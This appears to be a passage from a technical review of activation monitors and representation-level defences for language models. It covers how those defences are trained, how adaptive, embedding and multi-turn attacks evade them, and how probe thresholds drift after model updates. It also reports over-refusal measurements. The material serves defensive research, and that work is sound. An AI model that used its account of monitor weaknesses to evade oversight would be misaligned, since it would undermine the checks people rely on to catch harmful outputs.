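The harmful loss pulls each harmful activation away from its original value and towards c, the average of the current batch's harmful activations in the model being trained. The benign loss keeps each benign activation near its original value and away from c. A KL term again limits drift in the output. With RMU, the developer fixes the target before training, whereas c moves during training. To build a monitor, a developer could estimate c's final position from a large sample of harmful text.

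In the experiments, the distance d was an equal mix of straight-line distance and cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity), and the margins were 1,500 for harmful text and 500 for benign text. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so only straight-line distance can satisfy margins this large. Training may therefore make harmful activations unusually long, which would make them easier to detect with a monitor that measures length. Simko and colleagues did not check this.

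They also trained a second version on harder examples, to bypass the refusals that can hide a model's harmful activations. They inserted a small trainable module between two layers and trained it to make harmful answers more likely, which produced harmful activations that ordinary text would not. These made up 30% of the harmful examples. Every 30 steps they inserted a new module at a randomly chosen layer, so that the defence would not adapt to just one.

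### Four properties, and which of them a monitor needs

Simko and colleagues list four properties a defended model's activations should have. A "yes" in the table means the loss contains a term for that property.

| Property | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign activations stay close to their original values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful activations move away from their original values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
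| Benign and harmful activations differ from each other | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful activations resemble one another | No | Yes | Yes |

The property can still appear in practice when the answer is "no". Bullwinkel and colleagues found harmful and benign activations clearly separated in a rerouted Llama-3, although the loss didn't require it.

Separating harmful activations from benign ones matters most for detection, and making harmful activations similar to one another allows a simpler monitor. Moving harmful activations away from their original values helps disrupt an answer but does not help a monitor.

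RepBend shows why separation needs its own term. Suppose a benign activation is at (0, 1) and training moves every harmful activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The benign activation hasn't moved, and the harmful ones have left their original position and match one another, but no monitor could tell them from the benign one. RepBend would reward moving the harmful activations further, but its loss wouldn't depend on whether they moved away from the benign activation or stayed in line with it.

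Even a triplet loss of zero doesn't guarantee that harmful and benign activations are separated, because the loss only compares distances with each other. Suppose it uses straight-line distance and margins of 2, and the point c is (0, 0). Two harmful activations end at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each 5 away from its original value, and two benign activations stay at (0, 2.5) and (0, −2.5). The harmful loss is 3 − 5 + 2 = 0, and the benign loss is ReLU(0 − 2.5 + 2) = 0. Yet the benign activations are closer to c than the harmful ones are, and no linear probe can separate the two pairs, because both have the same average. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and would rarely line up this badly, but a developer would still have to measure the separation rather than infer it from the loss.

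### What the triplet loss achieved

Simko and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with two strong attacks. REINFORCE-GCG optimises a suffix, and the embedding attack optimises the input vectors directly. Two automatic judges assessed the answers. The HarmBench judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, which tends to depend on an answer's opening even if the rest is nonsense. The StrongREJECT judge grades how harmful the whole answer is, and the researchers counted a grade above 0.5 as a successful attack.

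| Llama-3-8B | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5% | 100.0% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0.0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with harder examples | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

The paper's main claims are that attack success falls from 29% to 5% under embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% under REINFORCE-GCG. Both starting figures are for the circuit-broken model, and the original Llama-3 did far worse. The 5% is for the version with harder examples, scored by the StrongREJECT judge, while the 0% is for the version without those examples, scored by the HarmBench judge. The samples are also small. Successes fell from 12 to 2 among 41 requests under embedding attacks, with each request attacked using six different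 settings, and from 11 to 0 among 80 requests under REINFORCE-GCG. The improvement over circuit breakers looks real, but most embedding attacks still succeeded by the HarmBench judge's standard.

The triplet loss helped Mistral less. Under embedding attacks, the StrongREJECT figure was lower with the triplet loss than with circuit breakers (34.2% versus 41.5%), but the HarmBench figure was higher (97.6% versus 85.4%).

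General ability hardly changed. Llama-3's GSM8K score went from 75.4% to 74.3%, or 74.9% with the harder examples, and its MMLU score stayed within half a point of the original. Simko and colleagues did not test for refusals of harmless prompts. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) later tested for them by retraining the earlier methods and using OR-Bench's harmless but toxic-looking prompts. On Mistral, the triplet method raised refusals by 17.6 percentage points, turned 33.6% of answers into gibberish and lowered the MT-Bench conversation score by 2.36 points out of 10. On Llama-3, retrained circuit breakers garbled 77% of answers. Tests that count only refusals miss this damage, so *AnchorRep* proposes also reporting the share of garbled answers to harmless prompts.

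These results are hard to reconcile with the triplet paper's finding that Mistral kept its abilities. However, OR-Bench prompts are much closer to forbidden subjects than the school exams and mathematics problems used to test those abilities, which may explain the difference. The retraining may also have used less suitable settings than the original training.

Simko and colleagues also tested the loss with parts removed. Without the term that keeps benign activations away from c, the embedding attack's StrongREJECT success rate fell from 12.2% to 7.3%, but its HarmBench rate rose from 65.9% to 78.1%. Success for a simpler suffix attack rose from 0% to 1.4%. The term most useful to a monitor thus had little overall effect on attack success, so researchers who measure only that have little reason to keep it.

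Another test relevant to detection compared how far each defence moved the activations of plain and disguised harmful text. The researchers altered 159 harmful examples by translating them into five languages or capitalising letters at random. For each example, they took the worst ratio of the altered version's movement to the plain version's, where 1 means that both moved equally far. By straight-line distance, the average was 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for the triplet loss. A trained signature is therefore more likely to carry over to disguised text under the triplet loss, although two activations can move equally far in different directions.

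### Harmless prompts near the boundary

Lu and colleagues designed X-Boundary for borderline prompts, the harmless ones that circuit breakers tend to reroute along with harmful ones. It keeps the rerouting and retain losses and adds a third:

separation loss = ReLU(cos(r′, b))

Here r′ is the new activation for a refusal of a harmful request, and b is the original activation for a borderline prompt with a helpful answer. The loss is zero when the two are at right angles. Lu and colleagues use refusals as a stand-in for harmful answers because, they say, the other two losses together move most harmful activations to where refusals are.

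On Llama-3, X-Boundary did as well against the strongest multi-turn attack as circuit breakers trained on the same harmful conversations, and it refused fewer harmless prompts. It refused 8.0% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, the same as the original model, and 28.7% of those in PHTest, while the circuit breakers refused 36% and 52% on the same two sets.

Better data accounts for part of this. Lu and colleagues took 500 borderline prompts from a larger OR-Bench collection and had GPT-4o answer them. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding these examples to the retain set cut OR-Bench refusals from 34.0% to 6.3%, and adding the separation loss then lowered them only to 5.3%. The loss reduced refusals more on collections from other sources. XSTest refusals, which the data had barely changed, fell from 18.0% to 10.4%, and PHTest refusals fell from 25.0% to 15.0%. The success rate of the strongest attack rose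 by two percentage points.

X-Boundary also worked on the reasoning version of Llama-8B, where circuit breakers had barely helped. The share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer fell from 55.4% to 13.3%. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may arrange their activations differently than standard models do.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces mistaken refusals to how safety training updates the weights. The updates that teach a model to refuse harmful requests point in similar directions, and those directions also make it more likely to refuse harmless lookalikes. The paper's method, GOAL, finds these shared directions and removes them from the updates that teach the model to answer the lookalikes, leaving the updates for harmful requests unchanged. A contrastive loss then separates harmful prompts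 from the lookalikes at the final layer. In relative terms, GOAL was up to 14% better than the next-best method at reducing mistaken refusals, and it was slightly better on safety.

Chen and colleagues also found that harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes were visibly separated at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat but overlapped increasingly in later layers. A monitor might therefore avoid some false alarms by reading a middle layer, without any retraining. However, the evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, and activations that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in the model's full activation space, which has several thousand.

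AnchorRep instead makes the defended model's activations on harmful prompts unlike those of a second, frozen model, so that attacks developed on one model are less likely to work on another. Wertheizer and colleagues measure similarity by comparing how the prompts relate to one another inside each model. This loss alone also garbled benign answers, so they added losses that hold benign activations in place and turn harmful ones towards a refusal direction chosen before training. Across five models, at most 1.1% of transferred attacks succeeded, no benign answers were garbled, and refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 7.7 percentage points. The fixed refusal direction would be an obvious direction for a monitor to check. The main loss compares two models and would not by itself separate harmful activations from benign ones.

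### Which papers measure detection?

The papers on RepBend, the triplet loss, X-Boundary, AnchorRep and GOAL evaluate their methods mainly on attacks, refusals and general ability. Some also show that the activations moved. Yousefpour and colleagues ran 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts through Llama-3 and found that RepBend had increased the average distance between the two groups' activations, especially in later layers. Lu and colleagues plotted borderline and harmful activations after X-Boundary training and found them clearly separated.

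Neither result gives a monitor's recall or false-positive rate. If a model doubled the length of every activation, the average distance between the groups would double, but no probe would classify them any better. Average distance also rises when harmful activations scatter in all directions, which makes them harder for a linear probe to detect. A better test would compare a probe's recall at a fixed false-positive rate before and after training.

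*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that, after models were trained against probes, refitted probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. The figures for the two original models were 0.88 and 0.89, so training preserved the signal but did not strengthen it.

*Safe Transformer* (2026) comes closer to a trained tripwire. It gives the model a safety bit, a single internal value that determines whether the model helps or refuses. The training data pair each prompt with a helpful answer under one setting of the bit and a standard refusal under the other, so the model can learn which to give only from the bit. In use, the model can set the bit itself from the prompt, and a developer can read it. The paper tests this on XSTest by counting helpful answers to benign prompts and refusals of harmful ones. If the bit controls the choice, those rates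 also measure how well it detects harm. But the bit records only a decision to refuse, so a monitor reading it would add nothing to the refusals that users already see.

### Training a separate encoder

A developer can also apply a separation objective to a different network, without changing the guarded model. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, do this with a sentence encoder, a small network that turns a text into one vector. They fine-tune it so that texts with the same label, harmful or benign, have a higher cosine similarity than texts with different labels. They then divide each class into 4 to 12 clusters and store each cluster's centre as a prototype.

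To score a new text, the detector finds its cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d₁, and to the nearest benign one, d₂:

score = e^(−d₁/T) / (e^(−d₁/T) + e^(−d₂/T))

The score depends only on the difference between the two distances, and the constant T controls how sharply it responds to that difference. With d₁ = 0.2, d₂ = 0.5 and T = 0.1, the score is about 0.95. A text that is equally far from both classes scores 0.5, even if it resembles nothing in the training data.

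Qiu and Li report detection figures that most papers on separation leave out. On WildJailbreak, the detector had an AUROC of 0.990, missed 4.7% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.9% of benign ones. On BeaverTails, where the label depends on the answer as well as the question, the AUROC was 0.877, and the detector missed 23.1% of harmful texts and flagged 15.1% of benign ones. If one text in 1,000 were harmful, only about 2% of flags would be correct even at the WildJailbreak rates. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms, because WildJailbreak's benign test prompts are designed to resemble attacks.

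Separation training contributed most to the detector's accuracy, raising it by between 9 and 18 percentage points on four datasets. A plain linear classifier on the same encoder was slightly better than the prototypes on WildJailbreak and BeaverTails. The prototypes did somewhat better than the linear classifier when Qiu and Li trained on one dataset and tested on another. Averaged over these transfers, the prototypes flagged 32.6% of benign texts and missed 26.1% of harmful ones, while the linear classifier flagged 47.3% and missed 16.7%. Either would be unusable as a monitor on unfamiliar data, because much of what the encoder learned about separating harmful from benign texts in one dataset did not apply to another.

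Training a separate encoder can't damage the guarded model, and later changes to that model's weights don't shift the encoder's vectors. The encoder also has no retain loss to satisfy, so training can rearrange its vectors freely. However, the encoder's only input is text, so it would miss a lie that looks just like an honest denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues could detect such lies from the model's activations.

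## Do these signals hold up against adversarial inputs?

The trapdoor monitor for image classifiers detected nearly all standard attacks but none of the attacks Carlini designed to evade it. Defences for language models may have the same weakness, because attackers can rewrite a prompt many times and keep the versions that work.

### Why a test has to be adaptive

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs attacks to defeat it. Developers often train or tune a defence on attacks like those on the list, so a low attack success rate on a static test may only mean that the defence stops attacks similar to those used to develop it.

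*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against adaptive attacks. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and 100% of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench requests. None of the 12 was a monitor that reads activations, so the study is only indirect evidence about probes.

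The gap between static and adaptive tests is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures it for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a web page. The best attack's success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% in static tests to 41.8% in adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B.

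Static tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to ignore an attacker's additions to a prompt. One trains the model to keep its activations consistent, and the other trains it to keep its written answers consistent. On GPT-OSS-20B, training on answers did better against static prompt injections. But when an attacker was trained on each defended model, 57.4% of attacks succeeded against the model trained on answers, compared with 37.0% against the one trained on activations.

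A defence's original results can still be correct even if it later fails an adaptive test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes its retests of published defences as a harder test, not a correction. A better attacker may still break a defence that survives an adaptive test.

### Circuit breakers tested again

Zou and colleagues reported that attacks on the model's input vectors succeeded 15.7% of the time against the rerouted Mistral and 9.6% against the rerouted Llama-3. These attacks can change the vectors freely, even to values that match no real word. In other fields, such unrestricted attacks are expected to succeed every time, so the low rates looked suspicious. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, July 2024) tested the released models with a stronger attack of the same kind, which succeeded on 100% of requests for both models.

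The revised figure overstates how much useful content an attacker would get. Schwinn and Geisler counted a request as a success if HarmBench's judge rated any of several answers harmful. When Simko and colleagues later tested the rerouted Llama-3, they counted only about a third as many successes with a judge that graded the whole answer as with HarmBench's. So the circuit breaker may still have spoiled many of the answers.

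An attacker needs the model's weights to change its input vectors, so Schwinn and Geisler call this an unrealistically strong attack on proprietary models and consider it relevant mainly to open ones. The same attack succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues' 2025 result is more worrying for a company that keeps its weights private, because they broke circuit breakers with ordinary text prompts.

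### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Attackers can also succeed without any optimisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied Crescendo, an attack that works towards a harmful goal through a series of harmless-looking messages. They ran 20 automated attacks for each of ten harmful goals. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against Llama-3-8B and 54.2% of the time against its rerouted version. The rerouted model's average attack success rate was 3.8% in Zou and colleagues' mostly single-turn tests, but those tests used different requests and a different judge.

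Bullwinkel and colleagues then examined five successful conversations. They applied their single-turn probes to each token of the final harmful answer while varying how many of the earlier exchanges the model could see. The answer's wording stayed the same, so any change in the classifications had to come from the context.

As the researchers included more of the conversation, the probes classified fewer tokens as harmful. The share usually fell sharply when they added the first earlier exchange, and with the full conversation most tokens counted as benign. The share rose again when they replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message made almost no difference, so the effect seems to come from the content of the earlier text rather than the number of turns.

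This can happen because each activation also carries information from earlier text. Suppose a linear probe flags scores above 0 and gives a harmful token a score of 1.5 after a blunt request. If a long conversation adds a vector c to the activation, the score becomes 1.5 + w·c. With w·c = −2, the score is −0.5 and the token passes. The probe was trained only on single-turn data, so training did not keep w·c close to zero for long conversations. A circuit breaker trained on the same data has a similar weakness.

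Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be responding to some other difference between short examples and long conversations. Either way, the monitor misses the harm. But if the activations still contain a sign of harm that the probes didn't learn, a probe trained on conversations might find it.

Later work suggests this is at least partly true. Kramár and colleagues included multi-turn attacks in the training data for their probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In testing, the probe they selected missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 9% of short attacks, and flagged 11% of benign conversations about security. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 63% of the multi-turn attacks. Another linear probe missed 5% but flagged 75% of the benign conversations.

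*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector has to consider the whole dialogue, since a single prompt may contain only part of the intent. DART, a monitor for agents proposed by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, attempts this by adding up changes in the activations. After each user message or tool result, it measures how far the activation has moved along a direction u:

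total = (h₁ − h₀)·u + (h₂ − h₁)·u + … + (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)·u = (hₜ − h₀)·u

h₀ is the activation after the developer's opening instructions, and hₜ is the latest one. The intermediate activations cancel out, so at each step DART is equivalent to a linear probe on the latest activation. Any advantage over an ordinary probe must therefore come from the choice of u. The researchers fitted u to agent conversations, then removed the average movement in benign conversations and the main directions in which that movement varied.

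On a benchmark that mixes a few harmful instructions into ordinary tasks, removing these directions raised the share of attacks detected from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model. There were no false alarms, but each model's test seems to have used only about 40 benign runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be several per cent. On a second benchmark, where every message advances the attack, DART caught every attack and flagged 12% of benign runs. These are good results for a linear monitor, but both benchmarks used a fixed set of attacks.

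### Do interventions isolate harm itself?

If a developer could find the exact part of an activation that represents harm, disguising a request would not help an attacker. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing methods find it. Two of these methods, LoFiT and ReFT, train small corrections to a model's activations, in this case on 10,000 illegal requests and 60,000 harmless ones. If the corrections had isolated harm, the model should also have refused illegal requests in unfamiliar disguises.

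These signals often did not hold up against adversarial inputs. With LoFiT, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2.5% of plain illegal requests but an average of 44.9% across six kinds of disguised request. The corrections were apparently tuned to something narrower than harm.

Yang and colleagues also claim to prove that removing a concept perfectly is impossible in general without destroying everything else in the activation, but their theorem is false as stated. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each set to 1 or −1 by a separate coin toss, and only the second represents harm. Setting the second number to 0 removes all information about harm, keeps the first number, and moves the activation by a squared distance of 1. According to the theorem, no method that keeps any information can move activations less than replacing them all with the average, (0, 0), which moves each by a squared distance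 of 2. The proof wrongly treats a quantity independent of harm as constant. Harm may still be too entangled with other concepts to remove cleanly in real models, but the evidence for this comes from the experiments.

Their alternative, COCA (concept concentration), trains the model to write out its reasoning about harm. Before answering, the model lists the concepts in a request, checks whether any are unsafe, and decides whether to refuse. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with illegal requests.

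| Method | Plain requests | Plain requests, with COCA | Disguised requests | Disguised requests, with COCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT | 2.5% | 0.0% | 44.9% | 10.4% |
| ReFT | 6.0% | 0.7% | 44.3% | 22.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 7.0% |

COCA helped LoFiT and ReFT a great deal but barely helped circuit breakers, which had already done well without it. So not every method that changes activations fails the way LoFiT and ReFT did. However, circuit breakers still let through 40% of one kind of disguised request, and they often produced gibberish. Another method of training a model to reason about safety reduced LoFiT's average to 17.1%, which suggests that much of COCA's benefit comes from reasoning before answering, whatever the format. The content of the reasoning also matters, since replacing the concepts with one generic phrase about ethical violations made all six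 kinds of disguise more effective.

COCA helps monitoring by producing written reasoning that a developer can read. It may also make the activations easier to classify, because two-dimensional plots of layer 16 showed a clearer separation between harmful requests, including disguised ones, and harmless ones. However, Yang and colleagues did not measure a probe's detection rate, and most of their disguised requests came from fixed collections, so COCA still needs to be tested against adaptive attacks.

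### Raising the cost of evasion

Inputs optimised against activation monitors have evaded them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites this as a reason not to treat its own low attack success rates as proof of security. Defenders reply that a monitor can still be useful if evading it takes a lot of work or ruins the answer.

Training on attacks can make evasion harder, but Nasr and colleagues report that training on a fixed set gives little protection against new attacks. Researchers working on image classifiers found that training works better when it keeps searching for new attacks against the current model, although it protects only against the kinds of attack included in the search. Covering enough kinds is difficult for language models because people can disguise a request in so many ways. Simko and colleagues applied a similar idea to activations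 by using harder examples for the triplet loss, with mixed results. Training on activations also did not always work against adaptive prompt injection, and it left Gemma-4-E4B vulnerable.

A monitor can also judge each answer in the context of its prompt. Cunningham and colleagues compared such a system with an older one that classified prompts and answers separately. Both systems read text rather than activations. Paid testers looked for a single method that would obtain detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five. The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries, so the difference could easily be chance.

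The time needed to find an attack gives some further support. Testers found four attacks on the older system that worked on all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours each. They found only one on the newer system, after 100 hours. Evasion also made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that disguised both the question and the answer. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise might lower the score less.

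These costs are highest when attackers have to practise on the live service, where the developer can notice failed attempts. If the monitor is public, or if attackers can train a close copy, they can practise in private. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to prevent this with a tripwire whose direction is secret. The developer draws a random direction k and fine-tunes the model so that harmful activations point towards k and benign ones point away from it. For each token, the loss is

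harmful text: KL − λ·r·cos(h, k)

benign text: KL + λ·r·cos(h, k)

KL is the usual penalty on drift in the output, λ sets the watermark's strength, and r rises from 0 to 1 so that later tokens count more. The monitor averages the cosine similarity over the answer, again giving later tokens more weight. An attacker who knows the method can build a copy with a different random direction, but a prompt that evades the copy may not evade the real monitor.

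Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with an automated prompt search. In the adaptive version, the search also looked for prompts that evaded a copy of the monitor. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Monitor | Ordinary search | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
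| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Secret watermark | 68% | 37% |

The paper emphasises the 37% figure, but an attacker who knows about the watermark can still use the ordinary search, which evaded it 68% of the time. The watermark still did best by that measure, though by a smaller margin. The adaptive search worked better than the ordinary search only against the ordinary probe, probably because anyone who trains a similar probe will find a similar direction.

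The watermark had an AUROC of 0.90 against the ordinary search but missed 68% of harmful answers at the chosen threshold. It also lowered the model's score on a coding test from 82.3% to 80.1%. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the monitor. Publishing the watermarked weights would probably defeat the watermark's purpose, because an attacker could look for the secret direction in the activations.

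## Does a monitor keep working after ordinary model updates?

A monitor can stop working without any attack. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, fine-tune them for new tasks and replace them with newer versions. Each of these updates can shift the activations that a frozen probe was fitted to.

An update can stop the monitor from reliably scoring harmful texts above benign ones. It can also raise or lower all the scores together, which leaves AUROC the same but changes the false-positive rate at the developer's threshold.

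### Damage to the ranking

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied the unchanged probes to updated versions of each. The probes were meant to detect harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and prompts that deserve a refusal rather than only sounding as if they do. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. With 12 kinds of update and five versions of each probe, Duan completed 2,520 tests.

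Some of the updates quantised the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Others added LoRA adapters, which a developer can keep separate from the weights or merge into them. QLoRA trains an adapter on an already quantised model.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, bitsandbytes library | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
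| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Fine-tuning clearly did more damage than quantisation, but the fine-tuning percentages are less certain than the number of tests suggests. They come from only four adapters on each of two models, and the tests for one adapter differ only in the probe and the layer. Some tests also used layers that a developer might never have chosen for a monitor.

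The damage varied widely between monitors. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57.1% of tests for the personal-information probes, 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal. The personal-information probes were the weakest to begin with, and some adapters had trained the models to handle personal information differently. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always damage its monitor, since adapters trained on refusals hardly affected Duan's refusal probes.

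That last result may not generalize. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on refusals and tested probes on XSTest, the collection Duan had used for the refusal monitor. The AUROC of their ordinary probes fell by between 0.048 and 0.081.

A small fall in AUROC can come with a larger loss of recall at a strict threshold. The median high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 of AUROC, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. Probes that read the model's response may also degrade more than those that read the prompt. In a smaller comparison of 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for response probes and 0.030 for prompt probes. This is a concern for monitors that stop an answer partway, because they have to read the response.

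In most cases the update moved the signal without erasing it. Duan refitted probes to the updated models in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusal after fine-tuning a safety-trained model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The internal signal for refusing a harmful request still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and became stronger. A monitor might therefore still recognise a harmful request after an update has made the model more willing to answer it.

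### Drift past the threshold

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for benign texts and 2 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign texts and 37% of harmful ones. Suppose an update then adds 1.3 to every score. Any benign text that used to score above 1.03 now crosses the threshold, so the false-positive rate rises to about 15%. Recall rises to 83%. AUROC stays at 0.92 because every score has risen by the same amount.

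In a service with a million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, this update would raise the number of flags from about 10,000 to about 150,000 and lower the share that are correct from 3.6% to 0.5%. If the update had instead subtracted 1.3 from every score, the monitor would have flagged almost no benign texts and only 5% of harmful ones. That error is more dangerous, and it is harder to notice because users are unlikely to complain about a drop in false alarms.

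*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a real update that closely resembles the example. Shire and Kim set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the base version of Mistral-7B, then applied the same probe and threshold to the instruction-tuned version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, the largest rise in 18 tests covering 16 updates between publicly released models. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test.

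The table shows six of the 18 tests. The first three used one set of labelled prompts and the last three used another, so recall is comparable only before and after the same update.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
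| Llama-3-8B base to Llama-3.1-8B base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 1.1 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The ratios are averages over many random divisions of the benign prompts, which is why the top one is higher than 15.12 / 1.01.

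The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, the update to Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2. That update also halved recall. All 18 probes would have passed Duan's criteria, which use AUROC.

Most of the increases came from updates to base models. Updates to instruction-tuned models usually changed the rate less, but Shire and Kim also used a different prompt format for those models, so they don't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

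The subject of the fine-tuning data may matter more than the amount. Shire and Kim trained adapters for Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with the safety data. Longer training did not increase the damage. Each adapter came from a single training run, so another run might give different figures.

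In both cases the average benign activation moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction. At the layer examined in detail, the cosine between the two was about 0.04 for the safety data and −0.001 for Alpaca. But the safety adapter moved the activations about 51 units, with each feature measured in standard deviations, so even a cosine of 0.04 meant a movement of about 2 units towards the harmful side, compared with almost none for Alpaca.

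Overall similarity between a model's activations before and after an update is a poor test of whether a probe still works. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96, but similarity fell as low as 0.56 when the same activations were expressed as sparse-autoencoder features. Even at 0.96, two vectors of equal length differ by 28% of that length, which can be enough to move a probe's score across its threshold.

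Quantised models need checking too, because Duan's reassuring results for them cover only ranking. Shire and Kim cite a study of another kind of compression, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. In that study, a harm probe's flag rate at a fixed threshold fell. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that deliberately harmful fine-tuning also left a probe with good ranking but a misplaced threshold.

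### Measuring the drift and resetting the threshold

A developer can detect threshold drift without collecting new labels by running the benign prompts that set the original threshold through the updated model and counting how many the probe flags. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, Shire and Kim found that this method identified 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC identified only 2% of the changed cases.

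Some errors are unavoidable with a small reference set. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate should flag about 10 of 1,000 benign prompts, but the count typically varies by about 3 by chance.

The count also captures changes in the spread of the scores. In the worked example, if the mean stayed at 0 but the standard deviation grew from 1 to 1.5, about 6% of benign texts would exceed the threshold. To test how much of the drift such changes explain, Shire and Kim adjusted the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation. The adjusted scores gave a false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 of the new one in 57 of 63 cases, compared with 46 when only the mean was adjusted.

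To repair the monitor, the developer chooses a new threshold that flags 1% of the stored benign prompts on the updated model. In the worked example, the new threshold would be 3.63, which returns the false-positive rate to 1% and recall to 37%. In Shire and Kim's nine tests of this repair, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

If an update makes a probe worse at ranking harmful prompts above benign ones, resetting the threshold does not fix the ranking. On the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, recall after the reset was 35.1%, compared with 39.6% on the base model. The loss would be greater for a probe whose AUROC had fallen further, such as Duan's personal-information probes. The developer also needs some labelled harmful prompts to detect this loss, because recall can't be measured on benign prompts alone.

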